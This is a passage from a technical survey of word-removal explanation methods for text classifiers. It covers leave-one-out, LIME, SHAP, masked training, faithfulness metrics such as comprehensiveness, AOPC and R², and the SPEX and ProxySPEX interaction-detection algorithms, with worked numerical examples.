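Log-odds don't solve the problem for words that are almost certain, though. In the paper's example, "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. All three words scored close to zero, and still did after the classifier's last layer was randomised three times. Since such a large change to the classifier left the scores the same, they can't reflect much about how it works.

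The same flaw may explain part of the original evidence. Punctuation and words like "to" are often easy to guess, so input marginalization would tend to give them low scores however much the classifier relied on them. The method measures how much a word adds to what a language model could infer from the rest of the text. That could be worth knowing, but a classifier can depend entirely on a word that a language model can easily predict.

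### Do larger groups make the problem worse?

Removing words probably does harm a classifier's predictions beyond the ordinary effect of losing information, but the two effects are hard to separate. In *Double Trouble*, LIME's altered copies lacked about half of their words on average, and accuracy on them fell by 16.4 points on film reviews, 25.7 on sentence pairs and 17.9 on reading comprehension. Some drop would be expected anyway, since a person who could read only half the words would also make more mistakes.

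A completely masked text gives a cleaner test. It contains no information except its length, so a classifier should choose the most common label. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) found that normally trained classifiers did worse than if they had always chosen that label. Missing evidence can't explain this result, because choosing the most common label requires no evidence from the text. The result also casts doubt on v(∅), KernelSHAP's baseline.

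More natural replacements also help when many words are missing. *Double Trouble* tested a version of LIME in which BERT fills every gap with its most likely word. In all nine comparisons, the words this version scored highest were more useful to retrained classifiers than ordinary LIME's, and removing them lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 6.6 points more. Its scores agreed slightly less with human highlights. Replacement brought no such gain for single words, so unnatural text seems to matter more when groups of words are removed. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a large language model write fluent alternatives, to avoid reducing "The movie was bad" to "movie bad".

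Deleting a single word can do more damage to a text than deleting a whole sentence, which usually leaves good English behind. Without "to", for example, "Her acting never fails to impress" becomes "Her acting never fails impress". KernelSHAP's scores depend much more than LIME's on the classifier's output for fragments, because KernelSHAP gives far more weight to texts with only one word left.

No removal method seems to remove all the evidence and still leave a natural input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) studied this trade-off for images and found that replacements that remove information more effectively also make images unfamiliar faster. Filling the gap with generated image content didn't solve the problem. A similar trade-off seems likely for text, since a filler that fits the sentence perfectly may restore the missing meaning or add a new one.

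### Training the classifier on masked text

Madsen and colleagues instead leave the altered text unnatural and train the classifier on text like it. During fine-tuning, when a pretrained language model learns a particular classification task, they leave half of each batch of examples intact. For each example in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens. BERT and similar models need this extra training because their pretraining masks only about 12% to 15% of tokens, and ordinary fine-tuning may erase what they learned about the mask symbol.

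Madsen and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Accuracy on intact texts didn't fall, and on completely masked texts the classifiers now did about as well as they would by always choosing the most common label. In a statistical test of the network's internal values, masked texts consistently counted as familiar only after the new training. They ran this test separately for each explanation method, because masking the most important words differs from masking words at random.

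Madsen and colleagues then masked tokens in the order given by each method and compared the loss of performance with that from random masking. On film reviews, leave-one-out beat random masking by 51.6 points, averaged over the whole curve, while the best method based on gradients beat it by 31.8. A search for the most damaging order reached 56.4. On another dataset, bAbI-2, the three results were nearly equal, at 40.2, 40.3 and 41.1. They recalculated the leave-one-out scores after each round of masking, which makes them better than a single set would be, because a redundant word can get a high score once its partner is gone.

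These results don't show how much the masked training improved the explanations. Madsen and colleagues didn't compare their classifiers with normally trained ones, because they consider the test invalid for those. The method also needs a model that can handle mask symbols, and training takes roughly twice as many passes through the data.

The biggest limitation of masked training is that it produces a different classifier, which may rely on different words even if it is equally accurate. For example, a classifier trained on text with gaps may rely less on any single word, which would lower its leave-one-out scores. This is no problem for someone who trains a classifier this way and then uses it, as Madsen and colleagues recommend. But someone who disputes a decision by an existing classifier needs an explanation of that classifier, not of a retrained one.

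*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* proposes a lighter correction that freezes the original network and trains only a linear layer on its outputs. This layer could correct a general drift towards one label, but probably not an odd reaction to a particular fragment. The explanation would also describe the corrected outputs, which may differ from the outputs that produced the original decision.

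### Should only trained interventions count?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of training on gaps into a condition for faithfulness. It counts an explanation as faithful only if it satisfies both "agreement" and "validity". Agreement means that the explanation's scores predict, within some tolerance, how the output changes under a specified set of interventions. Validity means that the model's training included those interventions or explicitly prepared the model for them.

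For a normally trained classifier, replacing the removed text with zero vectors, random tokens or arbitrary masks violates the validity condition. The paper presents a language model, Steerling-8B, that meets this condition for masking because it learned to fill in texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. Its score for an input token comes from ordinary leave-one-out, with the mask symbol replacing the token.

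The condition is useful for deciding what a method can guarantee, but it seems too strict for testing individual explanations. "Her acting fails to impress" is a normal sentence whether or not the classifier was trained on deletions, and the classifier's output on it is probably as reliable as on any other short review. The definition also suits Guide Labs, which proposed it and builds models that meet it.

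Validity does not solve the problem of interactions either. Leave-one-out scores exactly match the effects of single removals, but the scores for "never" and "fails" add up to far more than the effect of removing both words. These scores would fail the agreement requirement if the specified interventions included removing both words, even if the classifier had trained on every possible deletion.

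### How much does the choice of operator matter?

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) measured how often changing the operator changes the verdict on an explanation. They left the model unchanged because, they argue, an audit should concern the model in use. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), sentence pairs (e-SNLI) and news topics (AG News).

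For each text, one study kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and removed the rest, either by deleting them or by "retrieval infill", which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset and avoids tokens that signal a label. It then did the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of random sets that it beats at preserving the model's original output. This comparison partly controls for the strangeness of the altered text, because the random sets leave texts that are equally short or scrambled.

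The explanations came from gradients and from the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly the network draws on each token. So the study shows how operators affect tests of explanations, but it doesn't compare leave-one-out with group ablation. The table gives some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
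| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, short reviews | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1, long reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The explanation for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs looks excellent under deletion and worse than random under infill, a gap of 44 points. Such a large gap is unusual. On the three datasets with short texts, deletion gave a win rate at least 8 points higher than infill did in six of 21 comparisons, but the median difference was 1.7 points. Across all four datasets, changing the operator moved an explanation across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 cases.

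Whether deletion or infill has the higher win rate depends on text length. Deletion did better in two-thirds of the short-text comparisons, while infill did better for four of the seven models on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages the input severely, whereas infill preserves its length. This is plausible, but they didn't vary length separately from the dataset.

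For GPT-2, a model that predicts each word from those before it, replacing the removed text with a symbol worked much worse than deleting it. On 100 short reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion, but only about 13% with padding or the unknown-word symbol. A replacement that suits BERT can work poorly for another type of model.

Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and infill, and trusting an explanation more when the two agree, as they do for Qwen on sentence pairs. When they disagree, it's hard to say which is right. In the paper's example, infill turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an", which is no more natural than the "gorgeous seductive" left by deletion, even though infill is meant to give more familiar inputs.

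## How can faithfulness be measured fairly?

Changing how words are removed can reverse the ranking of two explanations, and so can changing the test. Most faithfulness tests remove words and record the classifier's output. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP produce their scores in the same way, so a test can favour whichever method removes words as the test does.

### Removing or keeping the top words

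Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order in which an explanation ranks the tokens. If top(k) is the set of the k highest-scored tokens, then

comprehensiveness(k) = v(N) − v(N without top(k))

sufficiency(k) = v(N) − v(top(k))

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficiency can be negative, because the top tokens alone sometimes make the classifier more confident than the full text does.

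*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) builds on earlier work to set out both measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, for text classifiers. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in probability after removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and sufficiency is the average fall when only those tokens are kept. For a 100-word review, comprehensiveness tests texts with 50 to 99 words left, while sufficiency tests fragments of 1 to 50 words.

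Papers average the results differently. The formula in *ERASER* divides the total by six, apparently counting the removal of nothing as a sixth size, while Delaunay divides by the number of sizes he tests. With five sizes, his convention makes the same result 20% larger. Rounding also affects the average, because 1%, 5% and 10% of a six-word sentence all round up to one word. If only "never" and "fails" affect the output in the running example, removing the top word lowers the log-odds by 4.5, and removing the top two or three lowers them by 1.5. Counting the one-word removal three times gives an average of 3.3, while counting each distinct size once, as Delaunay does, gives 2.5.

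Deletion and insertion curves avoid choosing particular sizes. For a deletion curve, a researcher removes the tokens one at a time, highest score first, and plots the output after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and restores the tokens in the same order. The area under each curve is roughly an average:

deletion area ≈ average of v(N without top(k)) over k = 0, 1, …, n

insertion area ≈ average of v(top(k)) over k = 0, 1, …, n

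A small deletion area and a large insertion area count as signs of faithfulness. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies both tests to regions of scanned pages. Many papers report the average drop in output instead of the average output, and call this drop the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. About half of each curve comes from texts with more than half of their words missing.

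### Predicting the output for random masks

An explanation with a baseline and numerical scores also predicts the output for any set of remaining tokens. R² compares the errors of these predictions with the variation in the outputs themselves:

R² = 1 − Σ (v(S) − predicted v(S))² / Σ (v(S) − average v)², summed over the test masks S.

Perfect predictions give 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. *ProxySPEX* (2025) uses 1,000 test masks for each text.

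A test that keeps each token with probability one half weights the masks as the Banzhaf value does. For a long review, nearly every test text then lacks about half of the words and is far from the original. In the "never fails" example, which shows how much this matters, R² gives equal weight to the four combinations of the two words, and leave-one-out predicts an output by subtracting the scores of the missing words from v(N).

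| Explanation | Baseline | "Never" | "Fails" | Pair | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −6.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | none | −2.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | none | −0.8 |
| Additive fit, equal weight on every mask | −0.75 | 1.0 | 0.5 | none | 0.1 |
| Fit with a pair score | 1.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

KernelSHAP gives each word the same score as the equal-weight fit does, so a reader learns the same thing about the words from either. The equal-weight fit has a better R² only because its baseline minimises the error on the test masks. If every test mask removed one word instead, leave-one-out would predict each output perfectly and have an R² of 1.

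### How a test can favour a method

When a test removes only the top-ranked token, no ranking can score higher than leave-one-out with the same removal operator, because leave-one-out ranks first the token whose removal lowers the output most.

This advantage can disappear when the test removes several tokens. Suppose four words affect the log-odds of a positive review. Either "superb" or "brilliant" adds 3, and having both adds no more. "Pleasant" adds 0.5 and "tidy" adds 0.4, regardless of the other words. The log-odds are 0 without any of the four and 3.9 with all of them.

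Leave-one-out gives "superb" and "brilliant" scores of zero, so it ranks "pleasant" and "tidy" above them. Shapley values rank "superb" and "brilliant" first, at 1.5 each. The table shows the fall in log-odds, or comprehensiveness, for each ranking.

| Words removed | Leave-one-out order | Shapley order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A test with one removal would favour the explanation that misses the two most important words. Sufficiency shows the mistake, because keeping only "pleasant" leaves the output 3.4 below its full value, while keeping only "superb" leaves it 0.9 below. But sufficiency is also biased. When a test keeps one token, the best possible method is to score each token by the model's output for that token alone, much as HEDGE does.

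With larger sets, a search that optimises the test's own measure has an advantage, as in Hase and colleagues' experiments. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) warn more generally that researchers may be validating one explanation with another.

Some tests are impossible for any list of single-token scores to pass. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, give the example of sensitivity-n, which checks whether the scores of the removed tokens add up to the change in output. Removing either "superb" or "brilliant" alone doesn't change the output, so both scores must be 0, but removing both words changes it by 3, so the scores must also add up to 3. A poor result here shows that the format is too limited and shouldn't be blamed on the method that calculated the scores.

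### Scores from different classifiers

Researchers also use these measures to compare classifiers, usually to argue that a new type of model is easier to explain. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies that compare AOPC across models, and they argue that such comparisons are invalid without an adjustment.

They start with two models that each output a weighted sum of four features. The first uses the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second uses 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both output 1 when all the features are present, and each model's weights are perfectly faithful scores. Yet comprehensiveness, averaged over removing the top one, two, three and four features, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it depends mostly on one feature.

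Interactions have an even larger effect. Suppose a model adds 0.7 if at least one feature of a pair is present, and 0.3 if at least one feature of another pair is present. Its AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.60, depending on the order of removal. If the model instead requires both features of each pair, the range is 0.65 to 0.925. The worst ranking for the model with synergic features therefore scores higher than the best ranking for the model with redundant ones.

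Normalized AOPC adjusts for these limits:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The limits are specific to each text and classifier. For short texts, Edin and colleagues find them by checking every order of removal. For longer texts, they use beam search, which builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the B most promising at each step. This takes on the order of B × n² queries for a text of n tokens, or about 50,000 when n = 100 and B = 5.

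On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A raw score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT one.

Normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of explanation methods in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and measure. The exception was sufficiency on the sentence-pair dataset SNLI. Edin and colleagues compared the raw and normalized rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For comprehensiveness on the news dataset AG News, the correlation was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. For a single text and classifier, normalization can't change the order of the methods because it rescales all their scores in the same way. The small changes in the methods'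 average rankings must therefore come from giving texts different weights.

A beam size of 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect, but haven't confirmed, that some words in AG News affect the output only when several are removed together, so a narrow search misses them. A normalized comprehensiveness of 1 means that an explanation ranks the tokens in the best order for this test, but its numerical scores could still be wrong.

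#### When the label refuses to change

Crothers and colleagues compared BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets by masking the top-ranked tokens until the label changed. Their fidelity measure is 100% minus the average percentage of tokens they had to mask. If the label never changed, they counted this as 100%.

BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally accurate at labelling Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, but fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. RoBERTa kept its label through every stage of masking for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments in the dataset weren't toxic, and removing words from an inoffensive comment will rarely make it toxic. A classifier that keeps its label on such a comment is behaving sensibly, but it gets a low fidelity score however good the explanation is.

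The predicted probability can also rise again as more words are masked. In the film review excerpt "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of the positive class from 99.1% to 71.7%, but masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. The explanation had correctly ranked the three influential words first, but a test that averages over all masking steps would give it a lower score because of the classifier's output on a nearly empty text.

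Crothers and colleagues therefore call what these tests measure "sensitivity to iterative masking". They still consider the measures meaningful for comparing explanations of the same classifier, the comparison that matters for leave-one-out and group ablation.

### An early comparison of the measures

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, tested which measures could distinguish real explanations from random ones. For each of three datasets and two types of classifier, they assembled 8,000 pairs of explanations, each pairing one from LIME, leave-one-out or a gradient method with one that assigned random scores. They counted how often each measure gave the real explanation the better result.

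| Measure | Real explanation rated better (BERT) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the label changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Correlation with single removals | 66.9% | 87 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the label | 8.1% | 1 |

Monotonicity compares the importance scores with the classifier's output as tokens are added from least to most important. The 8.1% comes more from ties than from wrong answers, because removing one token usually leaves the label unchanged for both explanations.

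Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they performed well and needed few queries. This was a useful early result, but distinguishing explanations from random scores is an easy test. A measure that passes it may still not show whether LIME or leave-one-out is more faithful. The measures also ranked real explanations in conflicting ways. For one sentence, LIME ranked best of four methods by the share of tokens removed before the label changed, but worst by sufficiency.

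The correlation measure is biased towards leave-one-out. Its formula compares each token's score with the output after removing that token alone. Leave-one-out calculates its scores from those same outputs, so its correlation is perfect by construction.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also train a classifier whose evidence they already know. They often do this by planting a shortcut in the training data, such as a made-up word that always appears with one label. If the trained classifier follows the shortcut, a faithful explanation should rank that word first. Brom's planted words are an example.

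Delaunay puts the rule in the classifier's instructions instead of its training data. He tells it to label a routine medical note as needing immediate care if the note contains certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". In 28 of his 86 cases, any one of two or three code words is enough, and in 16, two must occur together. The other 42 have a single active code word, sometimes in capitals or alongside an inactive decoy. This mix affects any overall result, because leave-one-out should find a single code word but miss interchangeable ones.

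A planted rule provides a known answer only if the classifier follows it. Brom's classifier did so only approximately for the words that had to occur together.

#### Artificial languages

*Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) uses artificial languages to test scores for pairs. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to distinguish well-formed strings from strings with one wrong symbol, until the networks made no mistakes on the training or test strings. They argue that a network can do this only by relying on the grammar, so the interactions in the grammar should also be in the network.

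In one language, the only rule is that the first two symbols must match, so "aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" isn't. The other consists of nested round and square brackets, where each opening bracket must have a closing bracket of the same type.

For every symbol in a relevant pair, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with all the other symbols and noted the position of its true partner. A result of 1 means the partner always ranked first, and random scores give about 0.5. They tested group ablation of both symbols and several interaction methods. They then applied four of these methods, including the three in the table below, to a RoBERTa classifier that judges whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. Here, they treated the word that each word grammatically depends on as its true partner.

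| Test | Replacement for removed symbols | Group ablation | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching symbols | Zero vector | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Matching symbols | Taken from well-formed strings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matching symbols | Taken from corrupted strings | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | Zero vector | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Brackets | The other type of bracket | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
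| Brackets | Symbols that fit the remaining string | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| English sentences | Zero vector | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| English sentences | Padding | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| English sentences | Random words, by frequency | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The choice of replacement often matters more than the choice of method. With zero vectors, no method in the table reliably identifies the partners in either artificial language, but with a suitable replacement all three identify them perfectly or almost perfectly. Swapping bracket types works well because the string stays well-formed when both brackets of a matched pair change, but not when two unrelated brackets change. English words have no obvious equivalent.

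Archipelago, which scores a group by keeping only that group, was even more sensitive to the choice of replacements. On matching symbols, it scored 0.24 when the replacements came from well-formed strings and 1.00 when they came from corrupted ones. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago consistently fails to find the right interactions, which fits its results on brackets but not this perfect score.

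#### From artificial languages to English

The results for artificial languages didn't predict those for English. Zero vectors did badly on the artificial languages but were among the better choices for English. Group ablation with padding had the best result of all on English, but with random words it was close to chance.

The English results are hard to interpret because nobody knows which interactions the classifier uses. A low score could mean that the method failed, or that the classifier doesn't rely much on grammatical dependencies. Longer sentences also tended to score lower, probably because each word has more possible partners. Jumelet and Zuidema describe transferring such results from artificial tasks to real ones as an open problem.

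Both artificial languages depend on symbols that must match. Neither tests the kind of redundancy that causes leave-one-out to miss "superb" and "brilliant", or has words whose meaning shifts with context. The tests also cover only pairs. Failing such a simple test is good reason to doubt a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method would handle a film review well.

### What a fair comparison requires

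Every method in a comparison should use the same removal operator for both scoring and testing. Otherwise, differences between operators alone may determine the result. Repeating the comparison with another operator is also useful, as *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) does for tabular data. Removing the five features that SHAP ranked highest changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for random features. With a different replacement scheme, the figures were 19.3 and 5.9, so the conclusion didn't depend on the scheme.

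The methods should also have the same query budget. Kang and colleagues give every method the same number of masks. Leave-one-out is hard to match to other methods because it needs only 101 queries for a 100-token text, while LIME uses 5,000 by default. One solution is to report results for several budgets. Another is to recalculate the leave-one-out scores after each removal, as Madsen and colleagues do, which takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 queries. R² should be measured on masks that are new to every method, so that none can do well by memorising them.

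Random baselines show how much of a result comes from removing any words, regardless of which ones. DeYoung and colleagues average ten sets of random scores. On e-SNLI, comprehensiveness was 0.437 for LIME, 0.105 for attention weights and 0.081 for random scores, so attention was barely better than chance. Attention's sufficiency was 0.583, worse than the 0.487 for random scores. Brom subtracts the deletion area for the explanation's order from the area for a random order, which corrects for texts where removing almost any word changes the decision. For methods that remove phrases, the random baseline should also remove phrases of the same length, because one long gap damages a text differently from many scattered gaps.

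Finally, a comparison should report results separately for several removal sizes. An average can hide that leave-one-out does better than other methods when one word is removed but worse when two are. Ranking-based tests ignore scores for pairs of words, so they can't show whether an interaction method has described a pair correctly. Checking that requires a measure such as R², computed on test masks that remove few words and on masks that remove many.

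## Can interactions in long texts be found without testing every combination?

A 300-word review contains 44,850 pairs of words, about 4.5 million triples and almost 20 billion groups of five. Methods that score every combination up to a certain size can't process this many. In tests by Kang and colleagues, such methods could score pairs in texts of up to 63 words and triples in texts of up to 31.

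SPEX and ProxySPEX, both from 2025, find interactions in much longer texts by assuming that most combinations don't matter. SPEX assumes that a few combinations account for most of the changes in the output (sparsity) and that these combinations contain only a few words (low degree). ProxySPEX also assumes that if a large combination matters, so do its smaller subsets (hierarchy).

### The Fourier form

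Both methods describe the classifier by Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius terms. Every set of tokens T has a coefficient F(T), and the output for any text is a sum of all the coefficients with plus or minus signs:

v(S) = Σ ± F(T), summed over all sets T

The sign is plus if an even number of T's tokens are missing from the text and minus if an odd number are. We calculate F(T) by multiplying each of the 2ⁿ outputs by its sign for T and averaging the results. The table shows this calculation for the "never fails" game.

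| Words kept | v | Sign for "never" | Sign for "fails" | Sign for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.0 | − | − | + |
| never | −1.5 | + | − | − |
| fails | −2.0 | − | + | − |
| both | 2.5 | + | + | + |
| **Coefficient** | 0 (plain average) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |

On the full text every sign is plus, and 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.5. When only "fails" is present, the signs give −0.5 + 0.25 − 1.75 = −2.0. Doubling the single-word coefficients gives the Banzhaf values, 1.0 and 0.5, and multiplying the pair's coefficient by four gives the interaction of 7.0. Similar formulas convert the coefficients into Shapley values, Faith-Shap scores and other indices without further queries. (*ProxySPEX* counts the tokens that are present instead of missing, which reverses the sign of the coefficients for sets of odd size.)

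The coefficients also show how much each combination contributes to the variation in the outputs, because the variance over all masks equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Here the variance is 0.25 + 0.06 + 3.06 ≈ 3.375, and the pair accounts for 91% of it. The short description of a classifier with the highest R² over all masks therefore keeps the coefficients that are largest in absolute value.

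Averaging over all the outputs also keeps small errors small. A Möbius term adds and subtracts outputs without averaging them, so a five-word term accumulates the errors of 32 outputs. According to Kang and colleagues, an earlier algorithm that searched for Möbius terms failed in practice because it amplified noise in this way.

### Do only a few small combinations matter?

Kang and colleagues' results for a sentiment classifier are encouraging. For reviews of 128 to 255 words, SPEX described the classifier with an average of 114 coefficients, including those for single words, out of more than 10³⁸ possible ones. The selected coefficients accounted for 82% of the variation in the classifier's outputs.

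However, SPEX can return only a small number of coefficients, so a low count doesn't show that few others exist. As reviews get longer, the count falls and the unexplained share of the variation rises, from 3% for reviews of 16 to 31 words to 29% for those above 1,000 words. A likely reason is that longer reviews have many weak effects that SPEX can't detect. The classifier's input limit may also contribute, since the standard version of this model accepts at most 512 tokens and can't respond to anything after them.

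*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that typically found 50 to 150 interactions per input. That work counted both AND interactions and OR interactions, in which any one of the words is enough. An input with few such interactions can still have many Fourier coefficients. For example, if any of ten words is enough for a positive label, that is one OR interaction but 1,023 equally large Fourier coefficients.

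There is also some evidence that interactions are of low degree, meaning that they involve few words. Kang and colleagues report that the combinations they find usually contain fewer than five words, and in Brom's experiment, single words and pairs were enough to describe most of the outputs for short requests. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which interactions between a few words were more robust to noise and generalised better than those between many. When they fine-tuned language models, the interactions that survived mostly involved few words, while those that disappeared tended to involve more and had positive and negative effects that largely cancelled out. But even if larger interactions are mostly noise, they still affect a classifier's output, so an explanation that omits them is less faithful.

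Random masks can also make the assumption look safer than it is. Suppose a long review contains ten words of praise, and the log-odds are 3 higher if at least one of them is present. A mask that keeps each word with probability one half removes all ten only about once in a thousand times, so their combined effect on the log-odds almost never changes. A description that ignores all ten words could still have a high R². Reviewers often repeat their verdict in long reviews, so such cases may be fairly common.

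### How SPEX chooses its masks

SPEX sets all its masks in advance so that it can later identify which combinations of words caused the changes in the output. It uses b imaginary switches and links each word to a random selection of them. For every setting of the switches, it masks the words linked to an odd number of switches that are on.

For example, suppose there are two switches, A and B. "Never" is linked to A, "fails" to B, and "impress" to both. As before, only "never" and "fails" affect the output.

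| Switches on | Words masked | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 2.5 |
| A | never, impress | −2.0 |
| B | fails, impress | −1.5 |
| A and B | never, fails | 1.0 |

Four outputs give only sums of coefficients, not a separate coefficient for every combination of three words. Adding the top and bottom outputs, subtracting the middle two and dividing by four gives 1.75, which is the coefficient for "impress" plus the coefficient for the pair "never" and "fails". These two can't be separated because "impress" is missing in exactly those rows where only one word of the pair is missing, so both coefficients enter each output with the same sign.

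To separate them, SPEX runs the four texts again with "never" added where it was missing and removed where it was present. This reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set contains "never". The sum changes to −1.75, so the large coefficient must belong to the pair and not to "impress" alone.

Flipping each word separately would take n extra rounds for a text of n words. SPEX flips groups of words instead, and each round shows whether the unknown combination contains an odd or even number of words from the group. The groups come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code developed for digital communication. SPEX can then identify a combination of up to t words in about t × log₂ n rounds, which is about 50 rounds for 1,000 words and t = 5.

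Smaller coefficients in the same sum can make some of these answers wrong. Basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of words in the combination plus the number of wrong answers is at most t. With t = 5, it is guaranteed to identify a pair despite three wrong answers, but a five-word combination only if every answer is right. SPEX also tries changing the least certain answers, so it sometimes succeeds beyond this limit.

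#### What happens when coefficients collide

Decoding can fail when a sum contains two or more large coefficients. SPEX therefore links the words to the switches in C different random ways, so that coefficients that collide in one arrangement are likely to be separate in another. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in every arrangement, which may leave another coefficient alone in a sum. It repeats this until it finds no new coefficients. The coefficients found form a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the classifier's output for any mask.

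This procedure works only if there aren't too many large coefficients. With eight switches, each arrangement has 2⁸ = 256 sums. If there are 100 large coefficients, each has a 68% chance of being alone in one arrangement and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one of three. If there are 1,000, these chances fall to 2% and 6%, so SPEX has little to subtract. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the coefficients aren't sparse.

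#### The number of queries

SPEX needs roughly

C × 2^b × t × log₂ n

queries. Kang and colleagues use C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, which gives about 25,500 for a 100-word text. The actual number is 31,488, because the codes come in fixed sizes and each arrangement also needs a round without flipping. The number grows slowly with length, reaching 43,008 for 1,000 words. Reducing b to 4 cuts it by a factor of 16, but leaves only 16 sums per arrangement to separate the coefficients. For texts of up to 14 words, running every combination would take fewer queries than this design.

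### How well SPEX describes a sentiment classifier

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They used 160 reviews, 20 from each of eight length groups, replaced masked words with the unknown-word symbol, and recorded the model's raw score for the positive label. The table shows the average R² over 10,000 random test masks per review. The additive column gives the results for a linear regression that weights all masks equally, and LIME's R² values were within 0.01 of these.

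| Words in review | Additive | Words and pairs (Faith-Banzhaf) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | too slow | 0.87 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | too slow | 0.82 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | too slow | 0.76 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.61 | too slow | 0.73 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | too slow | 0.71 |

SPEX isn't clearly better than testing every combination when that is feasible. Faith-Banzhaf with triples scored 0.98 on reviews of 16 to 31 words, slightly more than SPEX. But SPEX can still find interactions in longer texts. KernelSHAP had a negative R² in every length group above 31 words, although this test uses heavily masked texts, which suit its baseline poorly.

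In a removal test, Kang and colleagues used each explanation to choose the words whose removal should change the output most. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, SPEX performed about as well as the methods that score pairs. On reviews too long for those methods, it outperformed additive methods.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a true-or-false question about a modified version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got this wrong 92.1% of the time. KernelSHAP gave its most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a negative interaction involving both occurrences along with "pulling" and "lever". They think this may mean that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle.

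A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, a warning that pulling the lever could cause physical strain, and found an interaction between "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, as the scores suggested it would, even though the sentence gives a further reason not to pull the lever.

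### ProxySPEX: using decision trees to find interactions

Tens of thousands of queries may be affordable for DistilBERT but not for a large language model. ProxySPEX reduces the number by training a proxy, a second model that imitates the classifier's responses to masked versions of one text. It works as follows:

1. It draws random masks, keeping each word with probability one half, and runs the classifier on them.
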